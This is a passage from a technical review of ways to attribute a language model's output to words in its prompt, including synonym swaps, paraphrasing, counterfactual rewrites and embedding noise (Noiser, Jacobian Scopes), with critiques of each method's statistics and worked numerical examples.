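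The definition divides by the size of the change, but the published algorithm doesn't. Suppose swapping one word gives an E of 0.06 over an embedding distance of 0.6, and swapping another gives 0.03 over a distance of 0.1. The first word scores higher without the division, but dividing gives it 0.10 and the second word 0.30. The published algorithm therefore tends to give higher scores to words with distant substitutes. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours may lie at different distances and that reliable ones are hard to find.

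Dividing E by the size of the token change would still not match the definition. With cosine distance, E equals the squared distance between the two prompts' average response vectors, where each response's vector is scaled to length one before averaging. Halving a very small token change roughly halves the distance between the averages and so roughly quarters E. E divided by the size of the change therefore tends to zero for every token as the change shrinks. Taking the square root of E before dividing would solve this.

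The same identity means that E may not reflect a change in how varied the responses are. Suppose half the responses to the original prompt advise accepting a contract and half advise rejecting it, while the altered prompt always produces cautious advice in between. If the average vectors are the same, E is zero. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it should reflect more than a distribution's average, but it loses that advantage with cosine distance.

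### Small edits and sampling noise

DBSA takes its baseline of repeated runs from *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which covers perturbations of any kind. That paper compared the similarities among responses to one prompt with the similarities between responses to two different prompts. DBSA applies this comparison to single words, where the effects are probably smaller but the responses vary just as much.

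Noise in the energy formula can hide a small effect. The published code includes each response's distance from itself, which is zero, so D₀₀ and D₁₁ come out slightly too low and E tends to be positive even when the prompts are identical. If two separate responses lie 0.10 apart on average, the expected E for identical prompts is 0.005 with 40 responses each and 0.04 with five. A synonym that raises the average distance across prompts from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.02, which is four times the expected noise with 40 responses but half of it with five. A cruder edit that raised the distance to 0.30 would add 0.40 and be easy to detect with either number of responses.

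The random divisions in the significance test have the same upward bias, so the p-value accounts for it. The method requires many responses. For a prompt with 50 different words, using three substitutes per word and 40 responses per substitute requires 6,000 responses to altered prompts.

Testing that many words also produces false alarms. With one substitute per word, about one word in twenty would have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no swap had any effect. DBSA also averages p-values over substitutes, and the average is no longer a p-value. Three substitutes with p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.70 average 0.24, which hides two apparently strong effects. Reporting each substitute separately would show both effects and which swaps caused them.

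### The legal-advice example and the ablations

Rauba and colleagues compare two prompts that ask a model for legal advice. In the first, the output depended most on the alleged crime, and in the second, on a person's name that had no bearing on the question. They treat this as a reason to investigate further, which seems right. Because a name has no synonym, the test replaced it with other names, which can suggest a different sex or nationality, or a famous person. The score doesn't show which of these affected the output. The example also shades words from least to most important, so some word in every prompt will have the darkest shade, however small its effect.

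The clinical example shows why the shading needs a significance test. DBSA picked out the five highest-scoring words in a description of a patient with heart failure, but none of them had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable and that the highlighted words are appropriate. The model may be stable, but a test with too few responses would also show no significant effects. It is hard to defend the claim that the highlighted words are appropriate, because when effects can't be told apart from noise, their ranking may also be due to noise.

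They also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship), and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14. They take the low values as evidence that DBSA detects real differences between models, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Running the same model twice would show how much of the disagreement was noise.

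As Rauba and colleagues collected more responses, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became steadier on three prompts. This supports using large samples, but it doesn't show that each word's score is repeatable. Cosine, L1 and L2 distances (three ways of comparing the response vectors) ranked the words consistently. Rauba and colleagues say that they also varied the number of neighbours, but the appendix they refer to reports only the comparison of distance measures, so the effect of the number of neighbours remains unknown.

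The paper gives examples but no benchmark. Rauba and colleagues argue that their task is new and has no correct answers to compare results with. DBSA may well find words that deserve a closer look, but the paper doesn't show that it finds them more reliably than deletion or marginalisation.

### How often synonyms change answers

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested a similar method on prompts with a known answer. Their ZIP score measures how often a model's answer changes when they replace a word with a synonym or a related word, or remove it. They used about nine altered prompts per word and compared the results with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. On 20 prompts such as "Say the word green", ZIP identified the key word 90 per cent of the time for GPT-4o mini, against 60 per cent for LIME. This doesn't show that using synonyms caused the improvement, because ZIP changed one word at a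 time while LIME removed words at random, and replacing "green" with another colour changes the instruction itself.

ZIP scores also contain some sampling noise. For a prompt that tells the model to ignore irrelevant information, the top three words scored 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3 on a set of algebra problems. Scores this close suggest that the model often changed its answers whichever word the experimenters altered. The significance test allows for this, but the score doesn't subtract it. Individual synonyms could still matter. When "unrelated" replaced "irrelevant" in that prompt, GPT-4o mini missed numbers written as words and made calculation errors. In a translation prompt, "enhance" gave worse translations than "refine".

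Evidence on average accuracy is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a 2024 study, RAmBLA, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered questions almost as accurately after single-word synonym swaps. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, replacing one common term in a coding problem with an obscure technical one lowered the share of programs that passed the original tests by 25 to 35 percentage points. However, the replacements were often not synonyms. One series changed "characters" to "glyphs" and later to "phonemes", which are units of sound. A program that fails the original tests after such a change may be following the new instruction correctly.

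Replacing many words at once has a clearer effect. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite whole test items with synonyms, then tested 23 models on them. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by an average of 7.72 points. Larger models tended to lose more, partly because the smallest had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 per cent on the original items, about what guessing would give, and dropped by only 0.9 points. Kostić and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models rely on surface wording, but some of the loss probably comes from poor synonyms. In one item, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

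Two other studies found similar losses. *Prompt Engineering* (2025) found that replacing every noun with a less specific synonym lowered Mistral-Large 2's accuracy by up to 15.4 points. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model that marked students' answers and found that synonyms reduced its reliability more than typing errors did. Some of the synonyms had also changed the meaning or the grammar.

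Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *perturber*, a paper about a tool for making controlled edits, Tran (2026) reports that swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, because about as many answers went from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. These were not synonym swaps, but the same cancellation could occur with synonyms. Attribution explains one response at a time, so the near-baseline accuracy in RAmBLA doesn't show that a synonym would have left any particular answer unchanged.

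## Paraphrasing and rewriting larger parts of the prompt

Words such as "seven" and "of" have no usable synonyms, but an experimenter can reword almost any sentence that contains them. Rewriting a phrase, a sentence or a whole prompt also keeps the grammar intact. However, the attribution is less precise because a rewrite usually changes several words at once.

A prompt might read "The tenant gave notice on 3 May. Must she pay rent for June?" Changing the first sentence to "On 3 May, the tenant gave notice" is a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning and varies the form, so if the answer changes, it depended on the wording. A counterfactual rewrite alters one fact and keeps the rest, for example by changing the date to 3 April. If that changes the answer, the answer depended on the date.

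### Scoring a span by its paraphrases

To score the prompt, the experimenter divides it into spans, here the two sentences. A language model writes several versions of one span while the other stays fixed. The experimenter keeps only the versions that entail the original and are entailed by it. She then runs the model being studied on these versions and reports the mean and spread of the change in output.

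Suppose that the model answers only "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. These numbers are invented:

| Rewritten sentence | Passes the check? | Probability of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 3 May, the tenant gave notice. | Yes | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| The tenant handed in her notice on 3 May. | Yes | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Notice was given by the tenant on 3 May. | Yes | 0.74 | −0.06 |
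| The tenant gave notice before June. | No | 0.38 | −0.42 |
| Does she have to pay rent for June? | Yes | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Is she obliged to pay rent for June? | Yes | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Must she pay June's rent? | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |

For the first sentence, the accepted versions give a mean change of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The rejected version follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from it, since "before June" could mean March. Checking only whether each version follows from the original would have accepted it and moved the mean to −0.12.

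Rewriting the second sentence changes the answer by a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its wording matters more than the first sentence's, but the mean alone would hide this because two of the rewrites shift the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. Entailment applies to statements, so for a question the experimenter has to check that the same facts would answer both versions.

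Now suppose that changing the date to 3 April lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.25. The first sentence then has a large effect through its content (−0.55) and almost none through its form. Deleting the sentence would give a single number, from which we couldn't separate the two effects.

If the model writes free text, its answers vary partly because of sampling. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) splits the variance of the answers' embeddings into a part due to paraphrasing and a part due to repeated sampling from the same wording.

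Each of these scores applies to a whole span. "On 3 May, the tenant gave notice" contains the same words as the original in another order, so the change of −0.02 cannot be attributed to any single word. "Notice was given by the tenant on 3 May" changes the order and the verb form, and lengthens the sentence by adding "was" and "by". The change of −0.06 is the combined effect of these edits.

### From a span's score to its words

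With enough paraphrases, the experimenter could divide a span's effect among the edits by fitting a linear surrogate, with edits in place of removed units:

Δ = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_k e_k + error

Here Δ is the change in output, and eⱼ is 1 if the version contains edit j and 0 if not. In the example, replacing "must" with "have to" changed the probability by −0.15, and replacing "rent for June" with "June's rent" changed it by 0. If making both edits also changes the probability by −0.15, the two coefficients describe the data exactly. If it changes by −0.25, the formula needs an interaction term of −0.10.

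The method assumes that the experimenter has recorded every difference that matters. For example, "Does she have to" also adds "does" and moves "she", so the coefficient for "have to" includes the effects of those changes. The edits must also occur in different combinations, because if "have to" always appeared with "June's rent", a regression could not separate their effects. Finally, the effects must be additive unless the experimenter includes interaction terms.

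Even if all of this holds, the coefficient describes a specific replacement rather than the original word. Replacing "must" with "have to" gives −0.15, but replacing it with "obliged" gives +0.15. To give "must" a single score, the experimenter would have to decide how to combine the two.

Broad features of style may not explain much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used GPT-5.0 to code 50 prompts for models that grade other models' answers. The codes covered six kinds of wording, including role assignments ("You are an expert evaluator") and commands. None of the six was consistently associated with closer agreement between the graders. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared paraphrases of factual questions that made Qwen2.5-3B fail with paraphrases that didn't, and found much the same range of lengths and syntactic depth in both groups. Recording exact word changes might explain more,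 but these results give no reason to expect a short list of features to be enough.

### How much answers change with the wording

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed.

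Consistent answers aren't always a good sign. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent, which they could not fully explain. One possible reason is that some weak models picked the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent without using the question. Four of the weakest models had the same scores as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 per cent, as they would if they all did this.

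More recent models vary in how much paraphrasing affects them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions in three ways and recorded each model's largest loss of accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. None of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.18. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered every model's accuracy by at least 6 points. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that altered prompts account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, but that figure includes the effects of typing errors, stray punctuation and any randomness in a single run, so it doesn't measure paraphrasing alone.

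Some of the reported variation comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they took Gemma-2's answer to be the option it gave the highest likelihood. Its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead let the model write an answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

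This is strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the effect of wording on average accuracy, but weaker evidence about single answers. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under 12 templates. The verdict changed between right and wrong for seven questions (14 per cent), although the average barely moved. Across all six benchmarks, it changed for 27 per cent of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues took the single most probable token as each model's answer, so scoring may also explain part of their 15 to 30 per cent.

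*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes an extreme case. Across four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and wording explained 2.7 per cent of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the long responses that followed. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would raise the share of variance explained by wording to 70 per cent.

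Messing also examined a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether responses are acceptable. Wording alone explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, but the combination of wording and judge explained 12.4 per cent. A wording that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, so an effect measured on one model may not apply to another.

Rewording a prompt can have large effects that are not scoring errors. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank 20 genes from the same data, using two similar wordings. For some models the two lists had almost no genes in common, even when each wording gave a stable list across repeated runs. Repeating the same prompt would therefore not have revealed the effect of the wording.

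*AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an even sharper change. With one paraphrase in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the answer that the prompt endorsed in 4.2 per cent of cases, down from 70.8 per cent. The paper treats wording as part of what its test measures, not as noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly regards a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument. This view suits attribution, which aims to measure the effect of wording. But after a drop as large as the one in Twi, an experimenter should also check whether the two versions mean the same thing.

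Changing larger parts of a prompt usually affects the results more than rewording it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used two language models to play the participants in behavioural studies. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by 1.3 to 13.3 points, while switching between four designs for the simulated participant changed them by 3.2 to 24.4 points. The design had the larger effect in all four comparisons.

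### Minimal pairs

One way to avoid changing several words at once is to use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one or a few words. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" and the ungrammatical "Katherine can't help himself" differ only in the pronoun, so any difference in the model's response must come from the pronoun.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One prompt contains both sentences of a pair, each with a label such as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". A second prompt keeps the labels in place and swaps the sentences. For every token, the paper computes the perplexity, which is one divided by the probability the model gave that token. It then measures what share of the total change in perplexity between the two prompts falls on the words that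 differ, which it calls pivotal tokens.

Prins and colleagues found that, by their normalised measure, the pivotal tokens explained at most half of the change on three of the four main tasks (pronouns, nouns that don't fit their verb, and stereotypes). On DUST, a set of ambiguous sentences, these tokens sometimes explained all of it. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the expected ones.

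The limit of one half may come from the formula, which averages the shares of the pivotal tokens instead of adding them. Two words that together explained the entire change would therefore score about 0.5, and each example pair given for the three tasks has two pivotal words. The formula doesn't explain the DUST result, unless some of those pairs have only one pivotal token. In a control test with nonsense words, where a single real word should have explained the entire change, the measure reached only about 0.6.

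Raw perplexity also gives great weight to improbable tokens. Halving a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its perplexity by 2, while halving it from 0.002 to 0.001 raises its perplexity by 500. Prins and colleagues chose raw perplexity because logarithms would flatten such spikes, but this choice lets a few improbable tokens dominate the total.

The conclusion about other cues also has a problem. Changing "herself" to "himself" can alter the perplexity of the full stop that follows, even though the pronoun caused the change. The study shows where in the text the effects of an edit appear, but not that the model used something other than the edited word.

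### Counterfactual rewriting, from trained editors to general models

Two early systems for automatically rewriting text into counterfactuals appeared in 2021. Wu and colleagues' Polyjuice used a separately trained model to write varied counterfactuals for a sentence, and users could request a particular kind of change, such as a negation. MiCE, by Ross, Marasović and Peters, trained an editor to fill gaps in a text so that the result suited a different label, then searched for the smallest set of gaps that changed a classifier's prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor works in much the same way.

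An experimenter who changes a chosen fact, such as 3 May to 3 April, learns how much that fact mattered. If she instead searches for any edit that turns "yes" into "no", she finds one change that is enough. There may be many others, so a word that the search leaves alone isn't necessarily unimportant.

General-purpose language models can now write counterfactual edits without special training. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to make the smallest change that reverses a review's sentiment, and gives the example of turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". Even this simple edit changes the intensity of the sentiment as well as reversing it, because "dislike" is milder than "love".

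Researchers also ask a model to write counterfactuals for its own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model classifies a text, rewrites it with as few changes as possible to try to flip the label, and then classifies the rewrite. In one variant, it first names the main reason for its original answer and then edits that part. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the model must classify the rewrite in a new conversation, because its earlier answer can bias the second classification.

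These rewrites often fail to produce the intended answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B was asked to revise a mathematics problem about brownies to make the answer 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22. The models' own answers to their rewrites also missed the target in many cases. The models varied widely in how much of the text they changed.

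*iFlip* (2026) repeats the edit to try to raise the success rate. After each attempt, the rewriting model receives written feedback, the classifying model's confidence, and a list of the words that an attribution method scored highest. It balanced flipping the label with keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did. But because attribution scores guide the edits, the results aren't independent evidence that those scores are right.

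### When a rewrite changes something else

Models used to rewrite text tend to tidy it up as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they told it to change nothing beyond the requested edit. They were studying reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. To see how the tidying affects results, they tested a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel.

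One review started with a vowel and was full of typing errors, and the reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Based on these two versions, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the corrected version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewritten version has typing errors, and comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero for the vowel.

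The same method could work for the tenant's prompt. A model would change 3 May to 3 April and then back to 3 May, and the experimenter would compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the change, and if they add to the score without interacting with the property under study. Side effects that cancel over thousands of reviews may not cancel for one prompt, so attributing a single answer would require many rewrites of the prompt. The paper's tests covered reward models and a sentiment classifier, and it is still a hypothesis that the correction works as well for a language model's free-form answers.

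Rewriting twice doesn't restore lost content either. In another of their examples, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". The two rewrites match each other, but both describe a different relationship from the original.

Tidying affects paraphrases as well. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may have done little harm in their tests because GPT-4o put the questions into more standard language, which could make them easier. Using more than one rewriting model can partly guard against this. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) used two 7-billion-parameter models to both paraphrase and answer questions. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, with a drop in every pairing of the two models.

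Some paraphrases add a fact that is easy to overlook. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original a model's ideas are, used five rewordings of a prompt about a creature on an alien planet. One said the creature had "evolved" there, which points the model towards biology and away from, say, a machine. A strict entailment check should reject that version.

No entailment check will catch a change of emphasis or association. "Notice was given by the tenant on 3 May" states the same facts as the original but puts the notice first. "Handed in her notice" is also what people say about someone who quits a job. Both paraphrases entail the original and are entailed by it, so any effect of the new emphasis or association counts as an effect of form. That may be what the experimenter wants, but she shouldn't describe it as a reaction to superficial wording.

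Other edits change the task itself. If the experimenter replaces "June" with "July" in the tenant's prompt, the model is answering a different question, so a different answer doesn't show that it gave "June" any special weight. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and complete sentence fragments when paraphrasing. In HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, the model chooses which of four continuations best fits an unfinished passage. A paraphrase that finishes the passage may leave none of the four as a sensible continuation, and the lower score would then be little evidence of the model's sensitivity to wording.

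## Adding noise to token embeddings

An experimenter can continuously vary the strength of the noise added to a token's embedding. A little noise shifts the output slightly, and a lot obscures the token. Deletion, synonym replacement and paraphrasing can only change the text in discrete steps, such as from "doctor" to "physician". Adding noise also leaves the other tokens, their order and the length of the prompt unchanged.

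Adding noise to token embeddings requires an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, because an API accepts only text. Anyone who runs such a model can normally compute gradients as well, with far less computation. Noise is therefore worth using only where a finite change to the embeddings has effects that the gradient doesn't capture.

### Noise in causal tracing

Noise first became popular with language model researchers as a way to destroy information. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the parts of a model that recall a fact. They added noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored internal values from a run without noise, a few at a time, and scored parts of the model, rather than words in the prompt, by how well restoring their values brought the answer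 back.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used the same level of noise, three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If the embeddings are centred on zero, the noise is about three times as long as a typical embedding, and the noisy embedding points about 72 degrees away from the original. Little of the token remains, so adding this much noise is close to removing the token.

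Zhang and Nanda ran each experiment a second time with a replacement token instead of noise. To test factual recall, they wrote 145 pairs of prompts that had the same number of tokens but different answers. Both prompts in a pair are ordinary text, and the answer to one serves as a specific wrong answer for the other. Adding noise doesn't produce a specific wrong answer, so they used the one from the replacement version. This difference also matters for attribution, because after a replacement the experimenter knows what the model received instead of the original token, but after adding noise she knows only that the token was damaged.

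### How Noiser works

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, turned noise into an attribution method. They limit its size so that the model's prediction survives, and they score each prompt token by its effect on the next token:

1. Run the prompt and record the model's most probable next token and its probability.
2. Draw a noise vector n, with one random number for each coordinate of an embedding, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
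3. For each prompt token, find the largest scale k at which adding k × n to its embedding leaves the prediction unchanged.
4. Take the smallest of these limits and call it k_min.
5. Add k_min × n to one token at a time. The token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

Step 3 uses binary search, which tests the middle of a range, keeps the half that should contain the change, and repeats. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran ten search steps and used ten noise vectors to make the scores more consistent.

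One of their prompts is "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives this answer a probability of 0.70, and the search finds limits of 0.05 for "James", 0.08 for "sport" and 0.60 for "the". Each token then receives noise at a scale of 0.05. If the probability falls to 0.40 for "James", 0.55 for "sport" and 0.69 for "the", their scores are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.01.

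Repeating the search for every noise vector takes 11 runs per token for each vector. With 10 vectors, a 20-token prompt would need about 2,200 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

### Choosing the scale

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared k_min with six other ways to set the scale, using six models of up to 9 billion parameters and short factual prompts like the one about LeBron James. They measured faithfulness as the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent. A sum of zero means the attribution scores are no better than random ones, and a higher sum is better.

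| Scale of the noise | Average of six models | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest limit of any token (k_min) | 1.81 | 1.44 | 2.18 |
| One divided by the noise vector's expected length | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.79 |
| Random | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Each token's own limit | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| One divided by the expected size of its largest coordinate | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| Largest limit of any token | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
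| No scaling (k = 1) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.47 |

Dividing the noise by its expected length did better than k_min on both Gemma models, although the paper describes k_min as consistently the best. This scaling gives the noise a length of about 1 and needs no search, so a 20-token prompt takes about 200 runs instead of 2,200.

Keeping the prediction unchanged can't fully explain k_min's success. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues recommend k_min because, they argue, only this rule guarantees an unchanged prediction. But giving each token its own limit also keeps the prediction unchanged, by definition, and that rule did worse than a random scale.

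A likelier reason is that k_min gives every token the same small amount of noise. If each token instead received noise up to its own limit, it would be just short of changing the prediction, and the probability of the original answer might be about the same whichever token was perturbed. In the LeBron James example, the probability might fall to about 0.40 for each token, so "The" would score as high as "James".

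The other two fixed rules fit this explanation because they add far more noise. For embeddings of 2,500 numbers, an unscaled noise vector has a length of about 50. Dividing the vector by the expected size of its largest coordinate reduces its length to about 13, while dividing by its expected length reduces it to 1.

The search range also seems to be capped. Ten halvings give the stated accuracy of about 0.001 only if the range is about one unit long, and using the largest limit of any token gave almost the same result as k = 1 on all six models. In most prompts, at least one token probably reached the top of the range without changing the prediction. The search then underestimates how much noise that token tolerates, but this does not affect k_min if another token has a lower limit.

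### What an unchanged prediction shows

Binary search finds the right limit only if the prediction changes just once as the noise grows. This would always hold if the model's outputs were linear in the embedding, but a deep network is nonlinear, so its prediction could switch to "football" at a scale of 0.2, return to "basketball" at 0.3 and switch again at 0.6. A search from 0 to 1 would test 0.5 early, find the prediction unchanged and look only at larger scales, so it would report 0.6. If another token had a limit of 0.25, k_min would be 0.25, and adding noise at that scale to the first token would change the prediction despite its reported limit of 0.6. Testing a grid of scales would catch most such cases. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

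Using the smallest limit for every token makes scores comparable within a prompt, but the token with the smallest limit then determines the scale of every score. If the model gives "basketball" 0.31 and "football" 0.30, a tiny amount of noise can reverse their order, and every score will be tiny too. If the existing limits stay the same, adding tokens to a prompt can lower the minimum but not raise it. Scores of 0.05 in one prompt and 0.10 in another may therefore reflect different amounts of noise, so comparing them would be a mistake.

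Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also treat an unchanged prediction as a sign that the input has stayed in-distribution. An unchanged prediction limits how far the output has moved, but it doesn't show that the input resembles the model's training data. The pruned film reviews in the FRUGALPROMPT tests mostly kept their labels, although they were far from normal English. Conversely, replacing "LeBron James" with "Lionel Messi" produces an ordinary sentence but should change the answer to football.

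Models may even be able to recognise added noise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that they could do so when tested with two-choice questions, in experiments that perturbed one sentence's activations in every layer. Noise in the embeddings alone may be harder to recognise, but the result is a reason not to assume that noisy inputs look normal to a model.

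### What small noise measures

When the noise is small, a short calculation shows what the scores measure. Let f be the output of interest, for example the log-probability of the original answer, as a function of one token's embedding x. Let g be its gradient and H its Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For a noise vector ε whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation s,

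f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

The drop in output is therefore approximately

D ≈ −g·ε − ½ εᵀHε

Noise is as likely to point along the gradient as against it, so the term g·ε averages to zero. In the other term, the products of different coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to s². What remains is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, called its trace:

average of D ≈ −(s²/2) × trace(H)

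The result is different if the experimenter squares each drop before averaging, because positive and negative changes no longer cancel. The average of (g·ε)² is s²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and the Hessian adds only much smaller terms. Taking the square root gives the root-mean-square change:

root-mean-square of D ≈ s × ‖g‖

Suppose that s is 0.1 and that two tokens have gradients of length 2 and 0.5. Their root-mean-square changes are 0.2 and 0.05, so the first token ranks higher. If their Hessians have traces of −1 and −4, their average drops are 0.005 and 0.02, so the second token ranks higher. Both rankings are correct because the root-mean-square change measures how strongly the output responds to movement in a typical direction, while the average drop measures how much the output curves downwards around the current embedding. If a token's trace is positive, the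 noise raises the output on average, so its average drop is negative.

Noiser averages signed drops, so its scores resemble the second calculation when k_min is small. But ten noise vectors are too few to measure such averages precisely. The average of ten drops has a standard error of about s‖g‖/√10, which is 0.063 for the first token, more than ten times the quantity being measured. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 1,600 vectors. A solution that needs less computation is to use each noise vector twice, once with its signs reversed. The gradient terms of the two runs then cancel exactly, leaving only the effect of curvature. In Noiser, only the most fragile token is partly protected from this problem, because the search chooses a scale at which that token's noise almost changes the prediction, and its drop is usually positive.

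The choice of output measure also affects the scores. Noiser subtracts probabilities, whereas the calculation for the two tokens used log-probabilities. For a probability p, the trace in the formula for the average drop becomes p × (trace(H) + ‖g‖²), with H and g still taken from the log-probability. If p is 0.5, the average drops in probability are −0.0075 for the first token and 0.0094 for the second. The first token's average score has changed sign, with the same model and noise. The root-mean-square changes are half as large as before, so their order stays the same.

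### Jacobian Scopes

Small noise measures gradients and curvature, but an experimenter can also compute these directly. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the length of a gradient. In one example, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the single backward pass took 0.027. At that forward-pass speed, Noiser's 2,200 forward passes would take about two and a half minutes.

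They justify the score by the worst case. Among all changes to an embedding with the same small length, the one along the gradient g has the largest effect, equal to the length of the change times ‖g‖. Random noise of the same length has a root-mean-square effect √d times smaller, where d is the number of coordinates, because most of it points in directions that barely affect the output. This factor, which is 50 for 2,500 coordinates, is the same for every token, so the worst-case and root-mean-square effects rank the tokens in the same order.

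The three Scopes differ in the output they track. Semantic Scope tracks the logit of one chosen next token. When Llama-3.2 1B completed a sentence about a person's politics, Semantic Scope attributed "liberal" mainly to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Temperature Scope tracks a measure of the model's confidence. Fisher Scope tracks the whole distribution over next tokens, which suits translation and other tasks with many acceptable continuations.

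Fisher Scope has the closest link to noise. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. Without noise the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero and the leading effect of small noise is quadratic. Liu and colleagues show that

average KL divergence ≈ (s²/2) × trace(F)

Here F is the Fisher information matrix for the token's embedding, and it depends only on first derivatives of the network. Averaging KL divergences thus avoids the cancellation that affects signed drops, and noise-based methods could also average KL divergences. Fisher Scope keeps only the most sensitive direction of the output. On 1,000 story passages, that direction accounted for about 37 per cent of the output's total sensitivity, but including up to 256 directions improved the attributions only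 slightly.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of two older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but many of the gains were small. For Llama-3.2 1B on the story passages, the fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for the better older method and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison didn't include any noise-based methods, so it doesn't show whether the faster methods are less accurate than those.

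### HETA and flat regions

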